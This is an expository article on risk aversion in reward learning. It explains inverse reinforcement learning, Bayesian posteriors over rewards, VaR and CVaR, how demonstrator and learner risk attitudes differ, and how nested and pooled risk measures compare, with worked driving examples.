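# Risk-averse demonstrators and risk-averse learners in reward learning

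## Learning rewards from demonstrations, and measuring risk

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what a person wants from what the person does, then acts on that inference. It suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily score with a formula, such as driving. The person is called the demonstrator, and the system is called the learner.

In reward learning, either the demonstrator or the learner can be risk-averse. A risk-averse demonstrator may choose a slow, predictable road over a faster one that occasionally goes badly. A learner may act cautiously because the demonstrations fit several possible reward functions, and a given action would be disastrous under some of them. Researchers describe both kinds of caution with the same mathematics, sometimes even the same formula, so they are easy to confuse.

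### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that scores each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy once produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Because transitions involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the average of these returns.

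A handful of demonstrations is usually far too little to learn a separate reward for every state, so many authors describe states by features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, which introduced the cautious method BROIL, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) write a policy's expected return as μ·w, where w is the list of weights and μ is the policy's expected feature counts, meaning how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with discounting. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so the linear form is less restrictive than it seems.

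In a commuting example, one feature counts minutes on the road and another counts near-collisions. The main road takes 20 minutes and brings an average of 0.02 near-collisions per trip, while a shortcut takes 15 minutes and brings 0.1. If a minute has weight −1 and a near-collision has weight −c, the undiscounted expected return is −(20 + 0.02c) for the main road and −(15 + 0.1c) for the shortcut, so the main road is better whenever c exceeds 62.5.

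### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour in a given environment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and includes even a reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

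The commuter example has the same problem on a small scale. If the commuter always picks the better road and takes the main road every morning, c must be above 62.5. But 63, 100 and 10,000 all fit those choices equally well, and a hundred more mornings with the same two roads would not show which value is right.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, and Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this freedom by making the absolute values of the weights sum to one. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking of policies. It adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. These terms cancel along any path, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state.

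The remaining ambiguity about the reward can cause harm when the learner moves to a new environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect knowledge of a demonstrator's policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general state and action spaces: in one fixed environment, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in places the demonstrator never goes. The shaping terms depend on that environment's transition probabilities, so two reward functions that imply the same behaviour there can imply different behaviour once the probabilities change. And a commuter who never crosses a bridge provides no evidence about the reward there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also show that demonstrations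 under suitably different discount rates or transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant. Outside such settings, Skalse and Abate expect the ambiguity to be irreducible, because people can have several motives for doing the same thing (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### The Bayesian version

An algorithm that returns a single reward function leaves out the others that also fit the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping these alternatives and assigning a probability to each. Their motivating example has four states and an action that leads at random to one of three of them. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

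The method begins with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before the learner sees any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner has no other information, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero when most states are expected to have rewards close to zero, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards.

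It then needs a demonstrator model: the probability of each observed action given a reward function. The usual choice is the Boltzmann, or softmax, model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the expected return, under reward function R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in s. The rationality parameter β (some papers write α or c) sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For a commuter with c = 100, the expected return is −22 on the main road and −25 on the shortcut. The model predicts that this commuter takes the main road 95% of the time if β = 1, but only 57% of the time if β = 0.1.

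Bayes' rule makes the reward posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing demonstrations D, proportional to the likelihood times the prior: P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)·P(R). Suppose the learner considers only c = 50 and c = 100, with equal prior probability, and sees the demonstrator take the main road one morning. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.27 under c = 50 and 0.95 under c = 100, so the posterior probability of c = 100 rises to 78%. After three such mornings, it is 98%. With β = 0.1, it is only 55% after the first morning. The width of the posterior therefore depends on the assumed reliability of the demonstrator, β, as well as on the data.

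With many weights, nobody can list every candidate reward function, so the standard method draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler

1. starts from some reward function and solves the decision problem for it;
2. proposes a nearby reward function and works out its Q-values;
3. compares the two by likelihood times prior, moving to the proposal if it scores higher, and otherwise moving with probability equal to the ratio of the scores;
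4. repeats this many times and keeps a record of where it has been.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that, with a well-chosen rule for moving between reward functions, the sampler visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler needs only the ratio of two candidates' posterior probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute the posterior's normalizing constant, which is hard to do. Most of the computation goes into solving the decision problem repeatedly. PolicyWalk, the sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, reduces this work by starting from the previous solution, because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly.

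MCMC scales badly, and faster approximations vary a lot in quality. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. A 90% interval from an accurate posterior should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. Their own method's intervals contained it in 90% of states, and those of an earlier method, AVRIL, in 52%. A learner that uses an overconfident posterior to identify its worst cases will miss many of them.

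### Risk-neutral by default

A decision-maker is risk-neutral if only the mean return matters to them, and risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same mean. A Boltzmann demonstrator is risk-neutral because Q is an expected return. Lowering β makes its choices more random but not more risk-averse. For example, suppose one road always takes 20 minutes, another takes 10 or 30 with equal chance, and the return is minus the travel time. The demonstrator takes each road half the time, whatever the value of β.

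Bajgar and colleagues remark in a footnote that demonstrations under this model carry information only about the expected reward. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) object in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* that real people are often far from risk-neutral. Skalse and Abate list the assumption of risk neutrality among the known mismatches between IRL models and human behaviour.

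The learner is also risk-neutral by default. Policy loss is the difference between the best policy's return and a given policy's return under the same reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes expected policy loss, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. After one morning with β = 1, the posterior mean of c is 89, so this learner takes the main road. It would make the same choice if the posterior had a much longer tail but the same mean.

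### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of returns or costs into one number. The mean is the risk-neutral risk measure, and anyone who cares about more than the mean needs a different one. Singh and colleagues model people using the family of coherent risk measures. Two risk measures recur in reward learning, and both come from finance.

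Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level as the lowest amount that the loss has a 95% probability of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss beyond that amount, or the average over the worst 5% of cases. Commonly used levels are 90%, 95% and 99%.

If a policy has ten equally likely returns of 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 2 and −18, its mean return is 6. For the worst 20%, VaR is 7, the return that the policy reaches or beats in 80% of cases. CVaR is the average of the two lowest returns, (2 − 18)/2 = −8.

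| Worst share of cases | VaR, as a return | CVaR, as a return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | −8 |
| 10% | 2 | −18 |
| 5% | −18 | −18 |

In the last row, the worst 5% of the ten values is half of the single worst one, and no calculation can extract more detail than that. When a share doesn't cover a whole number of values, CVaR averages a fractional number of scenarios, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) show in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. The worst 15% here is all of the −18 and half of the 2, which gives (−18 + 1)/1.5, or about −11.3.

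If the −18 were −118, the VaR for the worst 20% would still be 7, but the CVaR would fall from −8 to −58. This sensitivity is a good reason to use CVaR when rare catastrophes matter. However, Sarykalin and colleagues caution that CVaR gives an adequate picture only if the model gets the tail right, and that VaR's insensitivity to the tail can be an advantage when the tail is poorly estimated. This caveat matters in reward learning, because the tail of the posterior depends on the prior and the demonstrator model.

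Papers define the risk parameter differently, and some measure returns, where higher is better, while others measure costs, where lower is better. Brown and colleagues use 0.95 to mean the worst 5% of returns. In Singh and colleagues' work, the parameter is the tail share itself, so 0.05 means the worst 5% of costs and 1 gives the mean cost.

| Work | What it measures | Parameter for the worst 5% |
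|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 0.95 |
| Brown and Niekum (VaR only) | policy loss | 0.95 |
| Brown and colleagues | return | 0.95 |
| Singh and colleagues | cost | 0.05 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | return | 0.05 |

Confusing a confidence level with a tail share can change the result substantially. In the list of ten returns, the CVaR for the worst 5% is −18, but entering 0.95 in a program that expects a tail share gives the average of the worst 95%, about 5.7, which is nearly the mean. The sign convention also matters, because CVaR is never below VaR when both measure losses and never above it when both measure returns.

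### Outcome risk and reward uncertainty

Neither formula depends on where the spread in the numbers comes from. Outcome risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in what happens when the reward function is known, such as traffic on a commute when the driver's goals are clear. More demonstrations don't reduce it, because watching a driver doesn't change the traffic. Reward uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty, is the learner's uncertainty about which reward function is true. Demonstrations can reduce this kind, though some may remain no matter how many the learner sees, because IRL is ambiguous.

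If the ten returns come from ten trips under one known reward function, the −18 was bad luck, and the next trip will probably go better. If they are one policy's expected returns under ten reward functions drawn from the posterior, the −18 is what the policy would average under one hypothesis about what the demonstrator wants. If that hypothesis is true, the policy will average −18 for as long as the learner uses it.

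## Sorting out whose risk aversion is meant, and about what

Calling a reward-learning system "risk-averse" doesn't specify who is averse or to what, since CVaR applies in the same way to bad luck and to a wrong guess about the reward. The term covers three design choices, which a designer can make in any combination.

### Three places for a risk measure

It is easiest to work with costs here, so lower is better and the worst cases are the highest. Let C_R(π) be the total cost of one run of policy π under reward function R, which is minus the return. A learner with room for every kind of risk aversion chooses the policy π that minimizes

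ρ_post[ ρ_out[ C_R(π) ] ], with R ~ P(R | D, ρ_dem)

Each ρ stands for a risk measure, such as the mean or the average of the worst fifth of cases.

- ρ_dem sits in the demonstrator model. It is the rule by which, as the learner assumes, the demonstrator scores an action with uncertain consequences. In the softmax model it takes the place of the expected return: the probability of action a in state s becomes proportional to exp(−β·ρ_dem[C_R(s, a)]), where C_R(s, a) is the random cost that follows the action.
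- ρ_out is the learner's own valuation of chance outcomes while it holds the reward function fixed.
- ρ_post is the learner's valuation across the reward posterior.

To score a policy, the learner draws reward functions from the posterior and uses ρ_out to reduce the distribution of outcomes under each one to a single score. It then uses ρ_post to combine these scores into a final number. ρ_dem affects only what the learner believes about the reward (the posterior), not how it uses those beliefs to score policies. Using the mean for all three gives the risk-neutral default of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

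The two learner terms follow a pattern from operations research. Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, applied an inner risk measure to a decision's losses under a given probability distribution, and an outer one to the posterior over that distribution's parameters. Many older methods are special cases. For example, using the worst case as the outer measure and the mean as the inner one gives a kind of robust planning that looks for the policy with the best expected value in the worst plausible environment. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that such a planner is averse to ignorance about the environment but neutral towards chance. He considers this natural when the policy will run many times, since good and bad luck then average out.

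That literature usually treats the environment's behavior as the unknown. In reward learning, the unknown is what the demonstrator wants, and the demonstrator's own attitude to risk affects the evidence, so the formula needs a third symbol.

### Where existing methods put theirs

Four lines of work cover most of the combinations in use. In risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, Singh and colleagues infer both a person's risk measure and their cost function. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) add a CVaR term to an imitation learning algorithm so that the learner has fewer very high-cost runs, "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced inverse reward design, which treats an engineer's written reward function as evidence of what the engineer wanted. The robot then plans cautiously given the remaining uncertainty.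 BROIL balances mean performance against CVaR over the reward posterior.

| Work | ρ_dem (demonstrator model) | ρ_out (chance outcomes) | ρ_post (reward posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | coherent risk measure, inferred from behaviour | the same measure, when the learner mimics the person | none; one fitted model |
| Santara and colleagues | none | CVaR of the cost of a run | none; an adversary picks the cost function |
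| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | mean (for the engineer) | mean | worst case |
| Brown and colleagues (BROIL) | mean | mean | weighted sum of mean and CVaR |

Although all four are called "risk-averse", they mostly address different problems. BROIL's learner is risk-neutral when the reward function is certain, and the learner of Santara and colleagues has no posterior over reward functions to be risk-averse about.

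Brown and colleagues make this distinction in the BROIL paper. They write that "we do not try to match the demonstrator's risk sensitivity", and that their policies can therefore be safer than the demonstrations. In a comparison of seven methods, they list a risk-averse expert and a Bayesian robust criterion as separate properties, and none of the seven has both. They describe the methods that copy an expert's risk aversion as concerned with aleatoric risk, and see no obvious way to adapt those methods to their own problem.

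This last remark is right if "adapt" means turning a procedure for copying someone's attitude to chance into a safeguard against reward uncertainty. But a designer can use both, because BROIL works with any posterior over reward functions, including one that comes from a risk-averse demonstrator model. The learner in the following example needs this combination.

### The driver and the verge

A driver on a narrow road meets an oncoming truck. Staying in the lane brings a 10% chance of a collision, with a loss of 40, and otherwise no loss. Steering onto the verge avoids the collision but brings a certain loss of v. The learner is given everything except v, for which it has a uniform prior between 0 and 30. It observes the driver steering onto the verge.

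What the learner can infer about v from this depends on ρ_dem. For simplicity, suppose the driver always takes the option with the lower score. For a risk-neutral driver, staying in the lane scores 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the driver takes the verge only if v is below 4. For a driver who averages the worst fifth of outcomes, that fifth consists of the 10% chance of a collision and another 10% in which nothing happens. Staying in the lane then scores (0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 0)/0.2 = 20, so this driver takes the verge only if v is below 20. The learner's posterior is therefore uniform on 0 to 4 under the risk-neutral model and uniform on 0 to 20 under the risk-averse one.

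The true v is 15. This driver really is risk-averse, since a risk-neutral driver would have stayed in the lane.

Later, in a new task, the learner must choose between the verge and a detour that costs 12. Neither option involves chance. The table gives the learner's score for the verge and the option it chooses.

| | Learner uses the posterior mean | Learner averages the worst fifth of hypotheses |
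|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral demonstrator model | 2: verge | 3.6: verge |
| Risk-averse demonstrator model | 10: verge | 18: detour |

Only the learner with both kinds of risk aversion takes the detour, because it compares 18 with 12. The other three take the verge and lose 15.

With the risk-neutral model, more caution would not help. The highest value of v in the posterior is 4, so even a learner that considered only the worst hypothesis would take the verge. This conclusion is weaker but still holds if the driver follows the noisier risk-neutral softmax model with β = 1. The posterior then has a tail above 4, but the average over the worst fifth is only about 5, and the probability that v exceeds 12 is below one in ten thousand. With the risk-averse model, mild caution is enough, because averaging over any worst share smaller than 80% raises the verge's score above 12.

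More of the same data would not help either. In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) prove that, for nested objectives of this kind, the best policy approaches the one for the true parameters if the posterior converges on those parameters. The posterior doesn't converge here because, as with the commuter's two roads, repeating the same choice adds no information. The choice of ρ_post therefore matters as much after a thousand swerves as after the first.

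Giving the learner the driver's attitude to risk, by setting ρ_out to the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, changes nothing in the new task. Under any fixed v, the verge carries a penalty of v on every run, so the average over the worst fifth of outcomes is the same as the average over all of them. The learner is unsure about v, but ρ_out doesn't act on that kind of uncertainty.

Copying the driver matters a great deal on the original road, though. Suppose the learner has the risk-averse demonstrator model and meets the truck itself. With the mean as ρ_out, staying in the lane scores 4, while the verge scores 10 or 18 depending on ρ_post. The learner stays in the lane, although the driver it learned from would always swerve. Caution about the reward makes it favour the lane even more, despite the collision risk, because it doesn't know the reward for taking the verge. If ρ_out instead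 averages the worst fifth of outcomes, staying in the lane scores 20 and the learner swerves under either choice of ρ_post. So "make the learner more cautious" is ambiguous, since caution about outcomes and caution about the reward can favour opposite actions.

The detour is also the wrong choice for some values of v. A driver with v = 5 would also have swerved, and for that driver the detour is worse than the verge by 7. Under the risk-averse model's posterior, the verge is better than the detour with probability 60%, and its mean penalty is 10. The cautious learner accepts an average loss of 2 to avoid the risk of a penalty as high as 20.

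### Why people confuse them

In the example, "averaging the worst fifth" means two different things. The driver averages over the worst fifth of what may happen on the road and gets 20, while the learner averages over the worst fifth of what the driver may want and gets 18. Papers on both subjects even introduce the formula with the same picture of a shaded tail.

The confusion also has a mathematical cause. A coherent risk measure satisfies four axioms, including that a cost that is never higher than another is no riskier, and that the risk of two costs combined is at most the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is the standard example. Singh and colleagues build their method on a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case mean, which is the highest expected cost over a certain set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst share α of outcomes, the set contains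 every distribution that raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α.

In the driver's case α is one fifth, so the factor is 5. A 10% chance of collision can rise to 50%, and 0.5 × 40 = 20, the same score as averaging the worst fifth. A driver who trusts the 10% and dislikes gambles therefore behaves just like one who cares only about the mean but suspects that the true chance could be as high as 50%, so an observer can't tell from the swerve which kind of driver it is.

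Decision theorists call dislike of known chances risk aversion and dislike of unknown chances ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball pays $10, and they still prefer it when a black ball pays $10 instead. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both preferences, because people would have to expect fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones out of 100.

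Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this, because both urns offer the same two prizes, $10 or nothing, and no way of valuing those prizes makes the two preferences consistent. Judging each bet by its worst case over a range of probabilities does explain it. If someone thinks the share of either colour in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60% and goes by the lowest expected payoff, a bet on the second urn is worth $4 whichever colour wins, against $5 for the first. The two attitudes can also occur separately. Someone who would rather have $4 for certain than a draw from the first urn is risk-averse but may not mind the second urn's unknown mix, and someone who prefers the first urn to the second may be risk-neutral.

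Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that coherent risk measures cover both attitudes, since people in dangerous situations probably have both. Their model assumes a demonstrator who knows which disturbances can occur but not how likely they are. There is little need to separate the two attitudes when predicting what a driver will do.

Copying such a driver doesn't necessarily make a learner cautious about its own ignorance, because the driver and the learner are unsure about different things. Under the ambiguity reading, the driver is unsure how likely a collision is, while the learner is unsure how bad it is to drive on the verge, which the driver already knows.

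Even when the unknown quantity is a probability, CVaR offers less protection than the worst-case reading suggests, because it only multiplies the probabilities it is given. If the learner has never seen a crash and estimates its probability as zero, CVaR leaves it at zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment where this seems to be the problem. A simulated car must reach a target, and a short route leads past a hazard that the agent has observed only a few times. One agent minimizes CVaR using its best single estimate of the crash probability. Another minimizes CVaR over a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are all plausible given the data. The agent with the single estimate is unsafe while observations of the hazard are scarce, but the agent with the credal set avoids the short route throughout. Both have the same attitude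 to outcomes, so the difference must come from how they represent what they don't know.

### Nesting two risk measures, or pooling everything

Instead of nesting, a designer who wants caution about both chance and ignorance might mix all the possible runs under all the candidate reward functions into one distribution, weighted by probability, and apply a single risk measure to it. The two procedures give the same result for means, because an average of averages is the overall average, but generally give different results for CVaR.

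Suppose a route has a 30% chance of scraping a hedge. The learner gives equal probability to two reward functions, one that assigns a scrape a reward of −100 and one that assigns it 0. Here are five ways to score the route, each using the worst fifth as the tail.

| Over chance outcomes (ρ_out) | Over reward functions (ρ_post) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | 15 |
| mean | CVaR | 30 |
| CVaR | mean | 50 |
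| CVaR | CVaR | 100 |
| one CVaR over the pooled distribution | | 75 |

In the second row, the mean cost is 30 under one reward function and 0 under the other, and the worst fifth of the posterior lies entirely in the first. BROIL scores policies this way when its weight on the mean is zero. In the last row, a costly scrape has an overall probability of 15%, which fills three quarters of the worst fifth. Both learners minimize CVaR over the worst fifth, but if the alternative is a detour with a sure cost of 60, BROIL's learner takes the route past the hedge and the learner with the pooled CVaR takes the detour.

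Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use a pooled CVaR. Their agent starts with a prior over how its environment behaves and learns more as it acts. Their example is an automated taxi that doesn't know at the start of the day how heavy the traffic is, and that would face the chance of red lights even if it knew. A terrible journey usually involves both heavy traffic and bad luck with the lights, and one CVaR over total journey cost covers the two together. They prove that this CVaR equals the mean cost under an adversary who can change both the prior and the probabilities within each environment, subject to one shared budget. For the worst 5%, the budget is a factor of 20, so the adversary could make a bad environment four times as likely and a bad run within that environment five times as likely.

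The same accounting explains the numbers for the hedge. With CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes, the pooled adversary can multiply probabilities by a total factor of 5. It can double the probability of the harsh reward function from 50% to 100%, which leaves a factor of 2.5 to raise the chance of a scrape from 30% to 75%. Nested CVaR gives the adversary a separate factor of 5 at each layer, which is enough to make both the harsh reward function and the scrape certain.

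Nesting can be more or less pessimistic than pooling, as Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) show in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*. They report that managers they spoke to expected applying risk measures repeatedly over time to always be more pessimistic. If one of the layers is replaced with a mean, the nested score is indeed no higher than the pooled one, as in the rows with 30 and 50. But if both layers use a real risk measure, the nested score can be higher or lower.

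*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) gives a small example where the pooled score is higher. It studies algorithms that choose an action from a random sample of data, so the outer layer is the randomness of the sample. One action always costs 1. The other costs 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The algorithm picks the first action a quarter of the time and the second otherwise. For both actions, the average cost over the worst half of outcomes (the CVaR) is 1, so the nested score is also 1. But in the pooled distribution, a cost of 2 has probability 3/16 and a cost of 1 has probability 4/16, so the average over the worst half is 1.25.

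The adversary's budget also explains this. With the worst half, the nested version lets the adversary at most double a probability at each layer. The pooled adversary triples the chance of the bad outcome within the gamble but multiplies the chance of the gamble by 2/3, so the overall probability of the bad outcome only doubles. The nested version doesn't allow this, because tripling exceeds the limit for a single layer.

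Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, argue for nesting, which they call composite risk. Their agent trains several learners on resampled data. The spread of returns each learner predicts represents chance, and the disagreement between learners represents ignorance. They prove that nesting two coherent risk measures produces a coherent one. They also show that a common alternative, which adds a score for chance to a score for ignorance, amounts to nesting with a plain mean as the outer measure, so it understates the effect of ignorance. In simulated highway driving among ten cars, their agent crashed less often with the composite measure than with the additive one.

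A simpler test used data drawn from mixtures of 100 bell curves and compared both measures with the pooled CVaR. The additive measure was always too optimistic, and the composite one came closer. This supports the composite measure over the additive one, but it assumes that the pooled CVaR is the quantity a designer should want, which is itself in question.

Pooling needs only one level of caution, and its result is easy to interpret as the average cost over the worst share of all possible outcomes. But the designer can't be strict about one source of uncertainty and relaxed about the other. Pooling can also produce inconsistent plans. Iancu and colleagues describe how a decision-maker who applies one risk measure to total cost can prefer one option today while knowing that they will prefer the other tomorrow, whatever happens in between. Nesting a risk measure at each time step avoids this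 inconsistency, but the final number is hard to interpret and has no simple relation to the measure used at each step.

In Ellsberg's urn example, if a person treats every mixture in the second urn as equally likely and pools the uncertainty about the mixture with the uncertainty about the draw, the chance of red is 50% in both urns, so any risk measure gives the two bets the same value. If the same person instead takes the mean within each mixture and then averages the worst fifth of mixtures, a bet on either colour is worth about $1 with the second urn and $5 with the first. People commonly prefer the first urn, which fits this nested calculation and contradicts the pooled one.

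Nesting over time steps creates a further difficulty for a learner that relies on people's judgements of whole runs. *RA-PbRL* (2024), which studies learning from comparisons between runs, constructs two policies with exactly the same distribution of total reward. Both have a pooled CVaR of 0.41, but CVaR nested step by step is 0.33 for one and 0.36 for the other. People who compare the policies by total reward would show no preference, so the learner could not tell from their answers whether to rank the policies equally or differently.

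## Modelling a demonstrator who may be risk-averse

A driver takes a detour that adds 15 minutes instead of a short road with a 10% chance of a collision. A learner uses this choice to infer how many minutes of delay the driver considers as bad as a collision. If the driver is risk-neutral, the answer is more than 150, since 0.1 × 150 = 15. If the driver judges each route by the average of its worst fifth of outcomes, collisions make up half of that fifth on the short road, so any value above 30 explains the choice, since 0.5 × 30 = 15.

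Here the risk-averse model shifts the reward posterior towards lower costs, because the unknown cost belongs to the risky option. In the verge example, the unknown cost belonged to the safe option, so the same model shifted the posterior towards higher costs.

### Risk measures and curved utilities

CVaR models aversion by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, and the learner can simply put it in place of the expected cost in the softmax formula. The older approach, expected utility theory, leaves the probabilities alone and curves the values instead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a demonstrator who maximizes

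E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps and U is an increasing utility function. A linear U makes the demonstrator risk-neutral, a concave one risk-averse and a convex one risk-seeking. The equivalent for costs is a function that grows faster than the cost itself. For example, a driver who squares every cost before averaging accepts the 15-minute detour if 0.1 × K² is more than 15², so the collision cost K must be above about 47.

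Lazzati and Metelli prove that U makes no difference to the best policy if nothing in the environment is random. Demonstrations from such an environment therefore contain no information about the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and the learner can ignore that attitude when inferring the reward from them.

When outcomes are uncertain, a curved utility can make the best action depend on the past. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already collected €1,000, but to take the €50 if they have nothing. The usual demonstrator models can't represent this because they let the action depend only on the current state. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their lab how they would act in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on the amount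 collected so far. The sample was small, but the problem was also very simple.

Singh and colleagues prefer risk measures to expected utility, partly because a utility curve that produces even slight risk aversion over moderate costs is known to imply implausibly strong aversion over large ones.

Combining a curved utility with softmax noise causes a further problem: of two people with equally noisy choices, the more risk-averse one may choose the risky option more often, according to *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026). Take a choice between €50 for certain and an even chance of €0 or €100, with utility U(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a, where a larger a means more aversion. With β = 0.2, a person with a = 0.02 gambles 12% of the time, and a person with a = 0.2 gambles 38% of the time. The stronger curve shrinks the utility difference between the options from about 10 to 2.5, so noise has more influence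 on the choice. The paper recommends families of utility functions that avoid these reversals. With CVaR, reversals can't occur when one option is certain, because more aversion lowers the score of the risky option and leaves the other unchanged.

### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Singh and colleagues infer a person's risk measure together with the weights of the person's cost features. They treat the risk measure as the worst-case mean cost over a set of probability distributions, which they call the risk envelope, and estimate this set instead of assuming a formula such as CVaR. The person is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and judges each action by its worst possible outcome if the envelope contains every distribution.

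The simplest version has a single decision and a known cost function. The learner starts with an envelope that contains every distribution. Each observed action rules some out, because a person who considered them would have acted differently. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, the estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Singh and colleagues prove that if the costs are strictly convex and the demonstrations cover the relevant states densely enough, the estimated envelope eventually predicts the person's actions exactly.

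When the cost weights are also unknown, the data constrain products of a probability and a weight. A large product may mean that the person thinks an event is likely or that they find it costly. Singh and colleagues give an approximate procedure for separating the probabilities from the weights, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

The exact method is intractable for longer tasks, so they use maximum likelihood instead, which lacks the exact method's convergence guarantee. They model the person as choosing from a fixed list of short trajectories by a softmax rule, scoring each with a risk measure nested over the coming random events. The learner then searches for the envelope and weights that make the observed choices most probable.

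Singh and colleagues tested this version on ten participants in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car continued as before (30% chance), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for one minute of training data and another of test data. Singh and colleagues compared this version with a risk-neutral model that had the same features and choice rule and used the true probabilities.

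The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, reducing the error by between 2.6% and 22% and averaging about 11%. It also predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten. The improvement was largest for participants who seemed most averse to risk or ambiguity. The two models did about equally well on a participant who followed at about three car-lengths and seemed risk-neutral. Another participant stayed about six car-lengths behind, and at one moment when the gap had narrowed, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 89%. The risk-neutral model predicted a wide range of trajectories, including some that would have narrowed the gap further.

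These results support using a richer demonstrator model, but they don't establish that the extra flexibility captured risk aversion. The cautious participant's envelope put the leading car's chance of braking at 50% to 85%, which excludes the true 30%. Another participant's envelope had a very low probability of braking and a wide range for acceleration. Perhaps these drivers simply misjudged the probabilities after so little practice. The risk-neutral model had the true probabilities built in, so it could not represent a risk-neutral driver with wrong beliefs. A risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities would have been a useful third model to compare.

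The fitted weights also differed between the models. For the participant whose envelope underrated braking, the weight on getting too close to the leading car was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive one. The risk-neutral model could fit the driver's caution only by penalizing closeness more heavily.

### A high cost or an averse attitude

Here are three drivers with different collision costs and attitudes, and the longest detour each would accept to avoid the short road.

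| Driver's attitude | Cost of a collision | Longest detour at 10% collision risk | Longest detour at 30% collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk-neutral | 200 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| averages the worst fifth | 40 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| squares costs | 63 | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |

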